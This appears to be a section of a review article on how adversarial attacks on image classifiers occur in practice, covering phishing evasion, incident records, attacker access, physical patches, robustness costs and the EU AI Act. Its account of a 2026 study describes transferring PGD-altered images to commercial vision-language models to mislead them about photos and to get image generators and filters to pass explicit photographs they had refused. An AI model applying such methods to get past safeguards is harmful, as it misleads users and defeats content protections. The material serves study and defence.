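The best evidence about what attackers do comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied a security company's detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, login forms and the general look of a page. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade it. The other pages they checked were unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

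The 100 pages were real attacks, and their methods were simple. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. The counts for all tactics total 147, so many pages combined more than one. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient.

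But the sample can't show that gradient attacks are rare. It includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, whereas PGD often produces wrong answers with high confidence. A page altered with PGD could therefore have passed without review. The researchers also picked suspicious pages by eye, so they could have missed small pixel changes. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients, and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

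A phishing page also has to fool its human victim. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots to 470 people. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the rest saw pages that had evaded a detector. People spotted the evasive pages that phishers had made, sampled in 2022, more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Among the evasive pages that the researchers made themselves, those with added typing errors were also easier to spot, but adding a background image, a row of pictures at the bottom or a visible password made no clear difference. Participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

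### What incident records leave out

Public records contain very few attacks of the kind that researchers study. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They found no incident that anyone had traced to gradient-based adversarial examples.

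The eight search results can't show how often attacks happen. A filter logs a successful attack as an ordinary accepted image, so the operator may never find out. A company that does find out may not want to publish it. The search would also have missed reports that described someone fooling a face scanner but used neither search term.

Famous cases are often less relevant than they sound. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight supposedly real-world examples, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, a research organisation. Most were academic experiments or weaknesses that researchers had reported to a company. The only clear malicious attack on a vision system targeted a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters used deepfakes to animate stolen photographs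 and obtained $77 million.

That fraud isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. The system may have recognised the stolen face correctly, but it wrongly accepted the face as proof that the person was there. A high score on any of the robustness tests for image classifiers would have done little to prevent it.

### How much access attackers get

Research and practice also differ in what the attacker can see. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry between April and July 2023. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About half had models in production, and about three quarters worked for companies based in North America or Europe. The survey covered all kinds of AI, not only vision.

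Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack, while 34.6% described one open to a black-box attack. The first figure probably understates what attackers can learn, because 48.1% said they fine-tuned models from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a substitute for the deployed model.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number needed in eleven papers on black-box attacks.

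| Queries allowed | Respondents | Attack papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

They conclude that research mostly assumes a number of queries that companies rarely allow. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher or doesn't exist. About 24% of respondents reported a higher limit or none, so the mismatch exists but is smaller than a row-by-row comparison suggests.

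Query counts are also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The winning team of two used 320 queries and submitted its last solution on day 42. The third-place contestant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but had finished by day 12. A criminal would probably have preferred to finish sooner, even with more queries.

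Few papers test systems like these. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20% experimented on a real system, and 27% didn't mention costs. The survey left out machine-learning conferences, where many of the image defences re-tested since 2018 first appeared.

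### Road signs, adverts and chatbots

Researchers have shown that adversarial examples can work outside a benchmark. In 2017 Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on stop signs and made a classifier misread the signs in most of the video frames they took from a moving car. They attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, not a self-driving car's complete system, and the stickers were easy to see.

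Another group printed a patch to wear on a hat so that a face-recognition system would fail to identify the wearer. Raff and colleagues note that the patch worked much less well against other face-recognition models, and that an odd sticker on someone's forehead may attract a guard's attention.

Florian Tramèr and other researchers attacked ad blockers that recognise adverts by their appearance. They fooled all seven detectors they tested by altering adverts, the logos that mark them as adverts, or other parts of a web page. An advertiser has a good reason to keep such changes subtle, because the advert still has to look attractive.

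The strongest recent evidence is a May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which images made on public models also fooled commercial vision-language models. They used ordinary PGD, usually with the standard L∞ budget of 8/255, to alter each picture until the public models represented it much like a chosen target.

| What the attack had to achieve | Altered images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
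| Make a model call a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8 | 37.5% to 100% across six models |
| Stop a model recognising a famous person | 90 | 84% to 96% across four models |
| Make it name another person chosen in advance | 90 | 22% to 54% across the same four |
| Make an image generator accept an explicit photograph it had refused | 100 | 82% to 94% across three generators |

Two commercial filters for explicit images also failed to flag any of the altered photographs. Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks as experiments and report no malicious use. They chose the original and target pictures by hand, and images with prominent text were harder to attack, so for some they raised the perturbation budget to 32/255. A real attacker, though, could also test pictures in private first. The companies have since released newer models, and results on those may differ.

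Zhang and colleagues argue that hiding the change now matters. If someone asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is real, the attack works best when the picture looks normal to that person, who then has no reason to doubt the answer. This is close to the kind of case Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find in 2018. The argument doesn't apply to the explicit photographs, where the attacker only needs people to recognise what they show. But those photographs got through with small L∞ changes, so the standard benchmark covers an attack that works on products people use.

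### Safeguards around the model

Raff and colleagues argue that, to reduce the damage from attacks, most companies would do better to change the system around a model than to make the model itself robust. The tax office, for example, could have required people to register in person and then sign invoices with a cryptographic key. Their other suggestions include limiting who can use a model, checking a random sample of its decisions, and retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working.

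They support this with a simple cost comparison. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. The two models then cost the same when

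$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = \big(c_n(1-p) + c_a p\big)(1-A+z)$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the break-even loss of accuracy simplifies to z = pA, where p is the share of inputs that are attacks and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives one attack per hundred inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared with ordinary ones were 7.6 points less accurate on average, so the ordinary model would be the better choice.

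The answer changes quickly when attacks cost more than ordinary errors. The break-even loss rises to 8.7 points if a successful attack costs ten times as much, and to about 48 if it costs a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. The formula above leaves out the extra cost of training a robust model. Raff and colleagues include it in a second version, which makes robust models harder to justify. The comparison also overstates what a robust model can do, since even the best CIFAR-10 networks classify only about three quarters of images correctly under L∞ attack.

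A classifier can be just one layer of a larger system. Facebook's spam protection, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, first checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then checks the content of a post. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't know which layer caught it, so it is hard to improve an attack through repeated queries.

Such layers are less useful against the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which may need only a single upload from a normal account. Only the content check would have much to detect, and the attack is designed to fool that check. Extra tools don't necessarily help either. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Donald Trump to resemble Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk, so a chatbot that searched for the picture could repeat the mistake.

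Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, starting with the models that a risk assessment finds most exposed. Products that attackers can take apart at home, such as antivirus software, also need robust models. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to become more common as companies fix easier weaknesses.

### A legal duty without a settled test

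In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The requirement explicitly includes measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate. High-risk uses include some AI systems for law enforcement, employment and credit decisions, but not ordinary phishing filters or ad blockers.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it six days before that date (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

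The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards before the rules apply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says work on those standards is still under way, so companies have no final test to follow. Article 15 itself doesn't specify an attack algorithm, an attack type, a perturbation budget or a minimum score.

The wording allows the approach that Raff and colleagues recommend, because it covers detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them. A company could also try to meet the duty with a high AutoAttack score. For a police face-recognition system, a regulator would then have to ask how the system handles disguises and printed patches, which AutoAttack doesn't test. If the final standards specify one fixed test, companies will have an incentive to build for that test, as designers of defences already do with AutoAttack.
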